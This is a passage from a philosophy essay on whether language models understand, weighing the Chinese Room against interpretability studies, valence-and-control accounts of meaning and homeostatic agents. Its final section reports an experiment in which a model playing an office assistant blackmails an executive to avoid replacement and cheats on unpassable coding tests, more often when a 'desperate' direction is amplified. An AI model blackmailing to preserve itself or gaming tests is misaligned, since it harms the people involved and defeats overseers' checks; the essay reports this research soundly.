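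Their main example of a concept comes from a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. A model usually spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts, so the researchers trained a second network to separate the overlapping patterns. This produced millions of separate patterns, including some for emotional expressions and one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge pattern became active when text mentioned the bridge, in several languages and under various descriptions, and when the model received a picture of it. The pattern reached its highest values only for that bridge.

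The researchers then held this pattern at ten times its normal maximum. Before the change, when asked about its physical form, the model said that it was an AI and had none. Afterwards it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its orange colour and its cables.

The pattern plainly affects what the model writes about the bridge. It is less clear that the pattern amounts to a concept, since people who have the concept of a bridge know that they are not one. Beckmann and Queloz point out, however, that a concept has to be something one can apply wrongly, and that function-based theories of meaning explain how a model's state could be wrong. This is a fair answer to the objection that the pattern represents nothing. But forcing the pattern's activation to ten times its usual maximum is better evidence of what the pattern can cause than of how the model normally uses it.

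The evidence on how language models recall facts is partly a proposed mechanism. In its simplest version, a single connection inside the model links the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge to a pattern for being in San Francisco, so the first activates the second. In real models many facts share the same connections, but experiments that interfere with particular layers have confirmed where most of the recall happens.

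Researchers found a mechanism called an induction head, which completes repeated sequences, first in a toy model and then apparently in large ones. If "Jordan" followed "Michael" earlier in a text, the mechanism makes "Jordan" more likely the next time "Michael" appears. It works equally well on random strings, and Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as understanding a principle. The same description would fit the operator's job in the Chinese Room well.

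### From a table to a rule

Their best example of a principle is a very small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on a circle. The circle had 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, so 55 plus 71 is 13 (126 minus 113). Nanda and colleagues gave the network only some of the 12,769 possible sums, with their answers.

At first it behaved like Block's machine. It soon got every sum in its training set right and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, it began to get nearly all of the others right as well. The researchers worked out how. The network turned each number into an angle and combined the angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

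cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

A full turn of a circle ends where it began, so the network did not need to subtract 113. It gave each possible answer a score that was highest when the answer's angle matched the total. One circle barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from its nearest neighbours, which score more than 0.998. The network therefore did the same sum on circles that turned at five different speeds and added up the scores, which singled out the right answer because only it scored high on every circle.

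To follow the change, the researchers disabled the parts of the network that did the trigonometry and measured how well the rest performed from memory. They also did the reverse, leaving only the trigonometry. They repeated both tests at different points in training and found that the rule had formed before the network did well on new sums. The sudden improvement came later, as a penalty on large connection strengths removed the memorised answers.

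Beckmann and Queloz think this network meets the main conditions that philosophers set for understanding an explanation. But by the definition based on intelligence density, it doesn't even know addition, because it can handle only 113 numbers. This disagreement is a reason not to treat either definition as the ordinary notion of understanding. Kaernbach's human participants learned the same general kind of arithmetic, with letters in place of numbers, and reported having no idea what the letters meant. They memorised a table, whereas the network found a compact rule, but nothing in that rule indicates that the symbols stand for numbers or for hours on a clock.

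Large models seem to use several circles at once for ordinary addition too. They also keep cruder methods alongside such rules, so two correct answers from the same model may come from very different processes. We can't tell from a good answer alone which process produced it, so even people who think only behaviour matters in the end have a practical reason to look inside the model.

### Can a model report its own states?

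Some of the newest studies test whether a model has any access to its own internal states. In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, Kim describes a 2026 study by Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic. Lindsey found the pattern of internal numbers for a concept, such as telescopes or ships, added it to a model's state, and looked at what the model reported about itself. The most capable model named the added concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. Random patterns of the same size had no comparable effect.

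In another experiment, Lindsey inserted a word the model had not produced into its answer. The model's next response described the word as unintended. But when Lindsey also added the matching pattern to the model's earlier internal states, the response described the word as intended. The preceding text was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the internal states.

A telescope pattern may simply make the word "telescope" more likely, as the bridge pattern made the model write about the bridge. The experiment with the inserted word is harder to explain this way. Still, Kim accepts that nobody has yet isolated a state inside the model that represents another of its states. In 2025 Song and colleagues tested 21 openly available models for a different kind of self-knowledge. They found no sign that what a model said about language matched its own internal probabilities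 better than it matched those of a similar model.

### Three dimensions of understanding

Kim uses these results to argue that "Does it understand?" is a bad question, because understanding has three separate dimensions. The structural dimension is how well a system's internal states match the relations between things in the world. The self-modelling dimension is how much the system's reports about its own states depend on those states. The phenomenal dimension is whether the system experiences anything.

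For the structural dimension, Kim cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who could read the coordinates of places and the dates of events from models that had learned only from text. When they altered the relevant units, the models handled questions about space and time differently. Other researchers found that models trained on pictures and models trained on text arrange things in similar ways. Gröger and colleagues reported in 2026 that the overall similarity shrinks considerably after correcting for model size, but that things close together in one model still tend to be close together in another.

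Kim then gives the Chinese Room almost nothing for structure or self-modelling, but a high mark for experience, because the man inside is conscious. Modern language models get a substantial mark for structure, a small one for self-modelling and a question mark for experience. Kim concludes that Searle was right about systems like the room, and that his example shows only that experience without structure and self-modelling is not enough for understanding.

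The separation is useful, but Kim's scores for the room are not justified. Searle's room answers any question as well as a native speaker, so, by the argument from arithmetic, its rule book must contain general methods. Kim gives it the low structural score of a simple 1980s program, but Searle meant his argument to cover every program. The high score for experience rests on the man's consciousness, though he is not conscious of anything the Chinese sentences are about. It also describes only the man, while the scores for structure and self-modelling are meant to describe the whole system. By the same method, a data centre would score high for experience whenever a person was inside it.

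Self-modelling is also a doubtful item on the list. People understand sentences in their own language with almost no idea how they do it, and Kim mentions a chess player who grasps a position at a glance but can't explain why. A better version of the proposal would ask separately what the operator has and what the system has. The operator has experience but no grasp of what the Chinese is about. If the system runs a modern model, it has a good deal of structure, but we don't know whether it has any experience. Searle's conclusion then holds for the operator on every dimension that concerns Chinese. For the system, it holds only if structure without experience doesn't count as understanding, which Kim leaves open.

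### The same sums by hand

Searle would reply that his operator could run a language model by hand. A trained model is a very long list of numbers, which could be printed in the operator's ledger, with instructions for combining them, mostly by multiplying and adding. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion such numbers and needs roughly one multiplication for each of them to produce one token. At one multiplication a second, the operator would take nearly 13,000 years to produce a single token, but Searle's thought experiment sets no time limit.

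The experiments would also work in the room. If the operator ran the Othello model on paper, a researcher could copy the numbers from his scratch sheets and use a probe to read off the board. If she changed a few of the numbers on the sheets, he would then produce moves that were legal only on the altered board, still without knowing that he was playing a game. Kim suggests that Searle's example would be less convincing if the person inside began to report, correctly, that he was processing something related to emotions. But if the room ran a model like Lindsey's, the report would be in Chinese, and the operator couldn't read it.

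So everything researchers have found inside language models could be present while the operator understands nothing. Searle would conclude that none of it is enough for understanding. But he would again be inferring the system's lack of understanding from the operator's, and defenders of the systems reply already expect the operator not to understand.

The studies help this defender with one complaint, that nobody can say where in the system the understanding is supposed to be. The defender can now point to a board, recorded as numbers in the scratch sheets, that researchers can find, read and change. Searle can ask what makes those numbers a board, given that the people who call them one are outside the room. The defender can answer that changing the numbers changes the moves, whatever anyone calls them. That answer is right about the structure, but Searle could accept it and still deny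 that a structure the system uses is understanding. More probes would not settle this, because both sides can already agree on what the probes would find.

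## Do valence and control escape the argument?

If using a structure is not enough for a system to understand, something else is needed. One suggestion is that it must matter to the system whether the structure is right.

Suppose someone passes a note into the Chinese Room warning in Chinese that the building is on fire. The operator looks up the characters and hands out a suitable reply, perhaps thanking the writer, but stays in his chair. Anyone who could read the note would run. The operator also wants to live, but the note's meaning doesn't affect what he does to stay alive.

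According to the valence-and-control account, a state means something to a system when outcomes are better or worse for that system and the state helps it control them. Valence is how good or bad a state or outcome is for a system, and control is the system's ability to change what happens by acting on its own internal states. A note with directions out of danger means something to a Chinese reader because she can use it to get out alive. On this account, the symbols mean nothing to the room, since nothing inside it is better or worse off because of what they mean. If the operator's answer implied that the man in Searle's story ate his burned hamburger, the people outside might be disappointed, but nothing inside the room would be worse off.

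The account could also help theories that base meaning on causes or functions. If a state's job is to protect the system from harm, then the state is about whichever of its many causes the harm depends on, and a failure to do that job is a mistake because it harms the system.

### Where the idea comes from

Nobody seems to have proposed the account in exactly these terms. Jovanović (2026) comes close in *From Chinese Room to Language Models*, which argues that the room lacks "consequence-bearing correction" and any witness to the consequences of being wrong about the world. The account's other parts come from work on emotion, intentionality and bodily regulation, most of which was written for other purposes.

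In *The Emotional Mind*, Cochrane proposes a basic kind of mental state that he calls valent representation. It works by negative feedback. It registers how far some condition is present and directly triggers a response that tends to increase or reduce it. Cochrane explains emotions as more elaborate versions of this state, and treats perception and belief as by-products of the same development. On his view, representing something, valuing it and acting on it start out as a single function.

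Anderson (2017), in *The Role of Valence in Intentionality*, asks whether a creature needs feelings such as satisfaction and frustration in order to have beliefs about anything. He starts from Frp, a robot imagined by the philosopher William Robinson in 1992 that can follow a map, catch buses, buy a prescription and bring it home. Robinson thought that Frp's word "pharmacy" was about pharmacies, but that its actions had "no point for it". He suggested that "understanding" covers both a connection to appropriate action and a connection to feelings. Anderson thinks readers disagree so sharply about the Chinese Room, which he compares to a Rorschach test, because functionalists have the first connection in mind and many of Searle's supporters have the second.

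Work on bodily regulation adds the idea of a machine that can be harmed. In 2019, Man and Damasio proposed that machines that had to keep their vulnerable bodies within safe limits would have states that mattered to them. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) lists battery depletion and sensor damage among the things such a machine could regulate, provided engineers build them into its control system rather than merely describing them in text. *Need is All You Need* (2022) applies the idea to a program that sorts things into categories, by making the program's own condition depend on what it sorts.

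Only *Machine understanding and the Chinese room*, a paper from 1988, directly targets Searle. It divides understanding into a formal and an intentional component. The intentional component requires that a symbol mean something to a subject. The paper treats this as a relation between the symbol and certain past and present states of the subject. Since we can define this relation by its causal role, a machine could have it. The paper sketches such a machine as a counterexample to Searle's argument, but allows that a machine without consciousness might lack full understanding.

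### A robot that needs charging

Imagine a robot whose battery is at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. Its target is 70, so it has a shortfall of 30. It can take action A, which will bring the charge to 60, or action B, which will bring it to 35. The valence of an action is the amount by which it reduces the shortfall:

valence = shortfall now − shortfall afterwards

| Action | Charge afterwards | Shortfall afterwards | Valence |
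|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 30 − 10 = +20 |
| B | 35 | 35 | 30 − 35 = −5 |

The rule is to take the action with the higher valence, so the robot takes A.

Suppose A is going to the charger and B is going the other way. The robot has an internal state, L, that normally becomes active when the charger is on the left, and the robot turns left whenever L is active. If L is wrong, the robot ends up at 35 when it could have reached 60. L therefore helps the robot control something that is good or bad for it. On the valence-and-control account, this is why L means, to the robot, that the charger is on the left.

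The battery also helps to settle what L is about. Suppose the charger has a blue light, so that L might be about either the charger or the light. If someone unplugs the charger but leaves the light on, a robot that follows L will lose charge. Its battery depends on the charger, not the light, which is a reason to say that L is about the charger and that the robot has made a mistake. This would be hard to justify on a theory that L is about whatever causes it.

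The operator could do this arithmetic by hand. He receives the numbers 40, 70, 60 and 35 on slips of paper, subtracts as his rules tell him, and hands out the symbol for A. Writing "+20" feels no better or worse to him than writing "−5". He doesn't need to know that the numbers describe a battery, and they could instead count tins of paint in a shop that aims to keep 70 in stock.

### If valence only guides behaviour

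Suppose valence is purely functional, meaning it is only its role in choosing actions. The operator can then compute it, and Searle can argue as before that the operator runs the whole program, valences included, and understands nothing. A supporter of the account has to answer that the valence belongs to the system, not the operator. That is the systems reply again, so functional valence doesn't escape Searle's argument on its own.

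More elaborate machinery doesn't escape the argument. *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024) describes a theoretical machine in which a "Fuel Gauge" processor sends out a strongly negative message when fuel is low. If the message gets into short-term memory, the machine broadcasts it to all its other processors, and according to the paper this makes the machine conscious of its need. But the operator could copy the message from one sheet of paper onto all the others. Cochrane thinks the simple form of valent representation can't explain why pleasure is pleasant or pain unpleasant, so he adds a second representation on top of it, but the operator could write that down too.

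Functional valence may still strengthen the systems reply by supplying a criterion for what the system's states are about. An observer can swap the names of two voltages in a circuit without changing anything the circuit does. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) give a reason to think that "good" and "bad" can't be swapped as freely. They argue that exchanging one person's red for another's green would have no consequences, but exchanging pleasure for pain would lead people to make choices that shortened their lives. Similarly, we can call the robot's valence whatever we like, but if we reverse its rule so that it takes B, its battery will eventually go flat.

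This is a good answer to the charge that valence is only a label, but it depends on a battery. The sealed room where the operator works on his slips has no battery, and the numbers fit the tins of paint equally well. So the defence already needs something besides the program.

Valence might also need to have meaning already, in which case it could not be the source of meaning. In *On Valence*, Carruthers compares the theory that valence is a command about an experience, such as "more of this!", with the one he prefers, that it represents how good or bad something is for the creature. On both theories, valence is already about something. A supporter of the valence account can reply that the simplest kind of valence is just a mechanism that pushes a system towards a target, and that only more complex kinds are commands or representations. This reply avoids explaining meaning by something that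 already has it, but makes it hard to deny that very simple devices have valence.

### Thermostats, phones and bacteria

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating when the room is at 18. It detects a shortfall and acts to reduce it. Schweizer points out that the metal element in a thermostat can reasonably be said to "represent" the temperature, but only in the weak sense that its state reliably correlates with the temperature. If an account based on valence and control implies that 18 degrees means "too cold" to the thermostat, it probably no longer addresses what Searle was asking about.

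Bishop, in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it*, says that thermostats have only "as-if" perception, because that perception depends on the people who designed them. This reason would not rule out real perception in a similar mechanism that nobody had designed. The valence-and-control account has a better one. The room's temperature can be good or bad for the people in it, but not for the thermostat, which works as well at 18 degrees as at 20.

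A phone is harder to exclude. In its power-saving mode, it dims the screen and stops background tasks so that its battery lasts longer. A low charge threatens the phone's own ability to keep working, and the power-saving mode is an internal state that helps it delay shutting down. Yet nobody thinks that the phone understands batteries or anything else.

A supporter could object that the phone's goal is not its own. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes this sort of objection to AI systems in general. It argues that they have values in the sense that they prefer some reactions to others, but don't experience valence because they lack an inherent drive. The objection also applies to the charging robot, since an engineer chose its target of 70.

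A bacterium swimming in search of sugar compares the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago, and changes direction less often when the concentration is rising. This comparison is much like the robot's subtraction. But nobody gave the bacterium its goal, and it may die if it fails. It therefore meets the conditions of the account better than the robot does, yet few people would say that it understands anything.

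The best response is probably to accept that sugar means something to a bacterium, in a very limited way. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) gives a formal definition that points in this direction. In it, an organism has a language that its body provides, a task it must carry out to stay viable, a set of policies it knows, and preferences between tasks. Each task it already knows how to solve is a "protosymbol", a reusable template for meaning. A supporter could then say that human language grows out of such templates. The 1988 paper similarly claimed only a primitive form of understanding for its machine.

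That is consistent, but it makes the account much less informative about understanding Chinese. If a bacterium has what the account requires, then valence and control are at most part of what it takes to understand a language, and we still need to know what else it takes.

### If the stakes must be physical

A supporter could require that the system itself be able to break down. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) define valence in terms of this kind of risk. They call a state terminal if the agent cannot leave it, as with death, and define an agent's integrity as its ability to stay out of terminal states. A change has positive valence if it makes the agent more likely to keep its integrity, and negative valence if it makes this less likely. Physical agents drift towards terminal states unless they act to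 prevent it, so their integrity is always at risk.

If the robot's charge falls to 0, it can no longer reach the charger. But writing "0" on a slip leaves the operator and his slips in the same condition as before. The sealed room contains symbols for a battery but no battery, so on this version of the account, we have a principled reason to deny that the room understands while allowing that a robot might.

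Accounts based on valence and control, like causal and function-based theories, require giving up Strong AI, because the robot and the room can run the same program while only the robot has anything at stake.

Searle can also answer as he answered the robot reply, by putting the man inside the robot. The man's subtraction now sends the robot to its charger, but he understands no more than before. Bishop and Nasuto endorse Searle's claim that perception and movement add "nothing by way of understanding". In their view, a signal such as 5 volts in a circuit is part of the physical world and produces a definite effect in a system set up to respond to it. The system can operate entirely through such effects, and meaning remains outside it. On that view, a battery gauge would only add another such signal.

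The supporter again has to say that the robot understands and the operator doesn't. But the robot now has something to lose that the operator doesn't, because it stops working when its battery runs out and he does not. This difference makes it easier to say which system is supposed to understand, and gives a reason for the choice that doesn't depend on the quality of its answers. Bishop and Nasuto could fairly reply that a system can break down without minding that it does.

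Physical stakes are also easy to add. Suppose we add a rule to the operator's book that he must burn the book if the number on the battery sheet reaches 0. The symbols now control whether the system survives, but it's hard to believe that the room is any closer to understanding Chinese.

A supporter might say that the burning is a penalty imposed from outside, whereas a living body falls apart by itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues draw a similar contrast with ordinary simulations, where reaching a terminal state usually just resets the program. But they also describe intermediate cases, such as a simulated agent that has to find a resource to keep its eyesight sharp, and they recommend simulations for research. If simulated damage can count to some degree, the distinction between described and real stakes is less clear than this version of the account requires.

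People also understand many things that don't affect their survival. A patient whose machines keep him alive whatever he does can still follow the news, and many people understand sentences about dinosaurs that will never help or harm them. For a robot that runs on electricity, "hamburger" is such a word. A supporter can answer that we learned to speak while many things mattered to us, and then extended what we had learned to dinosaurs. This is plausible, but it makes stakes a requirement for acquiring understanding rather than for having it. If someone copied an experienced robot's program into a computer with nothing at stake, we would have no clear reason, on this account, to say that the copy understood less.

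### If valence must be felt

The problem with the operator's "+20" seems to be that it doesn't feel like anything. Bishop makes the same point with the example of a joke told in English and in Chinese. The operator will never "feel the laughter" at the Chinese version, so Bishop concludes that the operator lacks an essential part of understanding, the experience of it.

Robinson has an imagined opponent describe a similar lack in robots. If a robot bought chops, cooked them and consumed them, the opponent says, its movements would have "a hollow core of pointlessness", however perfect they looked from outside. On this view, the point of what people do eventually depends on how things feel to them. Robinson himself thought a robot's words could have meaning even if it had no feelings.

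The joke example combines seeing why a joke is funny with enjoying it, but the two can occur separately. Suppose surgeons put an electrode in the operator's brain that makes him feel truly amused whenever a Chinese joke arrives. He will laugh in the right places with no idea what the jokes are about. Meanwhile, a severely depressed Chinese speaker may understand the same jokes well enough to explain exactly how they work, yet feel nothing. Amusement therefore seems neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding a joke.

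Anderson imagines two creatures that allow a more general test. Aval is consciously aware of what it sees and believes, but nothing is pleasant or unpleasant to it. Algedon feels joy, disgust and frustration, but is never consciously aware of what it sees or believes. Its cameras and computer store sentences in a "belief box", and Algedon feels happy if the box contains a sentence meaning that its dog enjoys being its pet.

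If feelings with a valence are what matters for meaning, then Algedon has real beliefs and Aval has none. Anderson takes this possibility seriously but admits he may end up rejecting the claim about Aval. That claim does seem wrong, because Aval is consciously aware of what "it will rain soon" means, and it is hard to see what else it would need in order to understand the sentence. Anderson replies that people who lived among Avals might stop caring how they interpreted them, and might sympathise with Algedons as fellow thinkers. These reactions are possible, but they would mostly be evidence of whom people care about.

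Algedon is a harder case because it resembles the operator with the electrode. A stored sentence sets off a feeling, and nobody is consciously aware of what the sentence means. But the operator has a mind apart from the program, while Algedon consists only of the cameras, the belief box and the feelings. Anderson concludes, more cautiously, that either kind of experience, Aval's awareness or Algedon's feelings, would be enough. The example doesn't show even this unless we already think that caring about a sentence's effects amounts to grasping it.

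His more modest suggestion is easier to accept. A creature that has never felt pain may not fully understand the word "pain", and words such as "gardening" may also draw some of their meaning from what people enjoy about the activity. A robot without feelings would then not fully understand some words, but it could still understand the rest. This doesn't explain why understanding is missing in the Chinese Room, since the operator doesn't understand the character for "seven" either.

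Requiring felt valence also assumes the answer to a disputed question. If only systems with feelings understand, we can't tell whether a computer understands until we know whether it feels anything. Searle denies that a program could produce feelings for the same reasons he denies it could produce understanding, so the account gives us no independent way to decide between him and his opponents.

### Can a mechanism be a feeling?

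Solms and colleagues try to avoid this problem by arguing that a certain kind of functional state simply is a feeling. Their argument has four parts:

1. A lack of oxygen in a burning building is bad for the animal caught inside, though it isn't bad for the universe. Valence therefore exists only from some point of view.
2. Needs differ in kind. If overheating is at 8 out of 10 and suffocation is also at 8, the animal can't treat them as a total of 16 out of 20 and reduce it by cooling down, because it would still suffocate.
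3. An animal can't attend to every need at once, so it has to give priority to one.
4. It has no direct access to its body or its surroundings. It has to infer their condition from limited signals, and it may be uncertain or wrong.

A state with all these features is subjective, has a distinct quality and stands out from the others. Solms and colleagues say that a feeling is such a state. They are developing an artificial agent along these lines, with three needs, in a simulated world. They contrast it with language models, whose mistakes have no consequences for their own survival.

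The operator could run this agent too. He would keep a separate sheet for each need, with an estimate of how urgent it was and how far to trust that estimate, and work on whichever sheet had priority, but he would feel none of the agent's needs. Solms and colleagues say that to experience such states "you have to *be* the system", and the operator isn't the agent. If that is right, his lack of feeling is no evidence against them. But this answer again relies on the systems reply, applied to feeling instead of understanding.

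The first step also has a gap. A drought is bad for a cactus and not for the universe, but it doesn't follow that the cactus has experiences. Solms and colleagues start with a limited sense of being bad from a point of view, which requires only that something can be harmed. The other three parts make the mechanism more like ours, which may be a reason to suspect that it feels something. But they don't close the gap, and the paper concludes only that such agents "may plausibly be said to feel something".

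### Control and the hungry operator

Valence and control can occur separately. If A and B would both bring the robot's charge to 60, the valence is +20 whichever it does, and it has no control over the outcome. A paralysed patient in pain has felt valence but very little control. A computer that runs an oil refinery controls a great deal, but nothing that happens there is obviously good or bad for the computer.

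Christov-Moore and colleagues measure control as empowerment, which depends on how much an agent's actions can influence the future. In the simplest case, where each action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. The robot can reach 60 or 35, so its empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the charger is broken and both actions lead to 35, its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0. Empowerment is also 0 when the battery is flat, because no action then makes a difference.

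The operator could calculate these logarithms as easily as he calculated the valences, so calculating control is no better an answer to Searle than calculating valence. But it might matter that the system's outputs actually keep it running.

We can test this by giving the operator that kind of control. Suppose the people outside feed him only when his Chinese answers are good. He feels hunger and relief, he has a body that can fail, and he has some control over both through the characters he hands out. But even if they feed him hamburgers for years, he still can't say what the Chinese word for "hamburger" refers to.

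So someone can have felt valence, physical stakes and real control while using Chinese characters he doesn't understand. A supporter of these accounts can reply that the characters do mean something to him, roughly "hand this over and you will eat". That seems right, but a sentence about the weather means the same thing to him as a sentence about hamburgers, because his dinner depends on whether he follows the rules, not on what the sentences are about.

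The account therefore needs a narrower condition. The good outcome must depend on whether the thing the state is supposed to be about is really there. The robot's state L meets this condition because the robot gains charge only if the charger is where L indicates. The operator's characters do not meet it. This addition turns the account from a rival to theories based on causes and functions into a version of them, in which what is good or bad for the system determines which causes count.

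The hungry operator also helps with the question of whose stake it is. If he is back inside the robot and somebody asks it in Chinese, "Are you hungry?", the answer will depend on the robot's charge, provided the rules take account of the battery gauge. The robot may truthfully say no while the operator is starving. In Cole's version of the room, the Chinese speaker's breakfast in Shanghai was only a story, but the robot's battery is real, and its charge makes the answer true or false.

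Stakes probably contribute most to the debate by giving the robot a condition of its own to talk about, one that is distinct from the operator's and doesn't depend on how we interpret its words. But they don't show that the robot understands its answer, since the phone can also correctly report that its battery is low.

Language models raise the same question about whose stake it is. If a model gives bad answers, the company may withdraw it and release another. The company loses money when this happens, but it isn't clear that this is bad for the model.

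### What the words mean and what they mean to you

The verb "mean" has two senses that are easy to confuse here. *A Theory of Foundational Meaning Generation in Autonomous Systems* (2024) distinguishes what a situation means to someone from the meaning of words and symbols. If a parrot squawks that it is going to mess you up, you know what the words mean, but you probably aren't frightened. If a man points a gun at you and shouts in a language you don't know, the situation means a great deal to you even though you understand none of the words.

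Valence and control explain directly why the gunman matters to you and the parrot doesn't, but Searle was asking about understanding the words. To answer him, a supporter of these accounts has to show how states that matter to a creature develop into an understanding of sentences, most of which describe things that don't matter to it.

Valence and control would not be enough to understand a story. A dog feels pleasure and pain, can be harmed, and has a good deal of control over what happens to it. Food means something to it on any version of the account. Yet it can't follow a story about a man who orders a hamburger and leaves without paying, because it lacks a detailed grasp of how words relate to one another and to the things people do in restaurants. Much of that structure is already in the operator's rule book.

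## Experiments on machines with good and bad outcomes

Researchers have programmed simulated agents that learn by the same rule as the imaginary charging robot. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring a reward. The designer normally decides what counts as a reward. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), Keramati and Gutkin proposed that an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body back into balance, a definition that would also fit animals.

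Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, set out the rule for a body with several needs. The agent has internal variables, such as energy and water, and each has a target. Its drive is the distance between its present state and its targets. If we use ordinary straight-line distance, the rule is:

drive = √(energy error² + water error²)

reward = drive before − drive after

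Suppose a piece of food adds 3 units of energy.

| State before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy 3 too low, water on target | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Energy 3 too low, water 4 too low | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Energy on target, water 4 too low | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The same food is worth less to a thirsty agent, and it is a punishment to one that has already eaten enough.

Agents can also learn to act before a need arises. In one simulation, a bell rang before the surroundings turned cold. At first the agent's temperature fell below its target every time. Later it learned to shiver at the bell, which warmed it enough to offset the cold. On the valence-and-control account, the bell now means something to the agent, since shivering early helps only if cold follows. But the agent has only functional valence, with nothing physical at stake, because its temperature is a number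 in a computer's memory and the computer runs equally well whatever that number is.

### Knowing about a need and having it

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) used the same kind of rule to find out when one agent will feed another. They based their simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. The simulation has two agents, each with either high or low energy, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. Only one agent can reach the food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

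An agent that responded only to its own energy rarely shared food, and letting it read its partner's energy made little difference. It began to share when the researchers added half of its partner's drive to its own. If it could also read the partner's energy, it learned to pass food when the partner most needed it.

The agent that could read its partner's energy had accurate information about the partner's need, but it didn't act on this information because its own reward didn't depend on that need. The simulation also shows how little is at stake for these agents. The run ended for both of them when the partner starved, yet the selfish agent did not learn to prevent this because its reward counted changes in its own energy and included no penalty for the end of the run. Even its own "death" was bad for it only if the reward formula penalized it.

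### Emotion-like control

*Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness* (Borotschnig, 2025) describes a more elaborate design, in which the agent's present needs and its memory of past situations together produce something like an emotion. Each remembered situation is stored with a tag for how good or bad it was. Suppose a hungry agent finds food in a place like one where it was harmed. Hunger favours approaching the food, but the memory of harm favours fleeing. The program combines the two into a single state, chooses a general policy such as "flee", turns this into a particular movement, and stores the result. The memory supplies only what Borotschnig calls a "hunch", so the agent never recalls the earlier episode itself.

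He then leaves out features that major theories associate with access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and report. The design has no central workspace from which many parts of the system can take and reuse information. The system does not represent its own internal states or combine separate episodes into a life story. Any learning that adjusts its parameters happens within one module at a time.

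Borotschnig concludes that emotion-like control can do without all of these. He does not claim to have proved that the agent would feel nothing, and calls such systems only "plausibly access-excluding". Solms and colleagues might suspect that similar machinery feels something. The "Fuel Gauge" machine counted as conscious only because of the kind of broadcast that Borotschnig's design forbids. Everyone would agree that his architecture has functional valence, but whether it has felt valence depends on which theory of consciousness is right, and we could not find out by building the agent.

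### Points against pain

Language models have no energy or temperature to regulate, so the first tests of valence in these models relied on descriptions of pain and pleasure. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) gave nine models a game in which the model picks 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points, and tries to score as many as possible. All nine picked 3 in all 50 runs. The researchers then told the models that picking 3 would also cause momentary pain, and varied its intensity from 1 to 10 or from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In a second experiment, they told the models that picking 2 would bring pleasure.

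On the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ took the points when the pain was slight and mostly gave them up once the pain passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain. Oddly, Command R+ went back to taking the points when the pain was "excruciating", and Claude 3 Opus refused to play in all 50 runs that offered "extremely intense" pleasure. One of its refusals mentioned addictive substances. Keeling and colleagues suspect that safety training explains much of this.

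The pain in the game was only a word, and picking 3 did not change the model. A model could give up points because it has learned how people weigh pain, just as a novelist knows that a character will pull her hand out of a fire. Keeling and colleagues allow for this reading and warn against drawing conclusions about sentience. The experiment shows that described pain can affect a model's choices in a graded way, but it does not show that the model has a state that is bad for it.

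Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, repeated the game with a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B, and examined the numbers it computes internally. From the model's first two layers onwards, they could use these numbers to separate pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly. This isn't very impressive, because one set of prompts contains the word "pain" and the other the word "pleasure", and a simple count of the words in each prompt could also largely separate them. A more informative result is that they could change the model's preference between 2 and 3 by adding the difference between its average "pleasure" and "pain" states to its internal numbers. The numbers that carry the distinction can therefore influence the model's choice.

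### Making a model desperate

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) reports a similar but much larger experiment by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories about each emotion without naming it. They averaged the model's internal activations over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average for all emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. This gave them a direction for each emotion, which they could measure in the model's activations on other texts or add to those activations.

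The directions respond to more than emotional words. When a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol, raising the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams strengthened the "terrified" direction, though the user sounded just as cheerful.

The researchers then asked the model to choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and used its choices to give each activity a rating like a chess player's. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

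In another test, the model played an office assistant called Alex, which learned from company emails that another AI system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model because the finished version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Without intervention, the early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" direction raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" instead lowered it to zero. In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers suppressed "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they strengthened it. It sometimes cheated without any sign of desperation in its text.

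These effects are large, but good and bad valence don't explain all of them. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. Desperation seems to matter because of what desperate people do, not simply because it is unpleasant.

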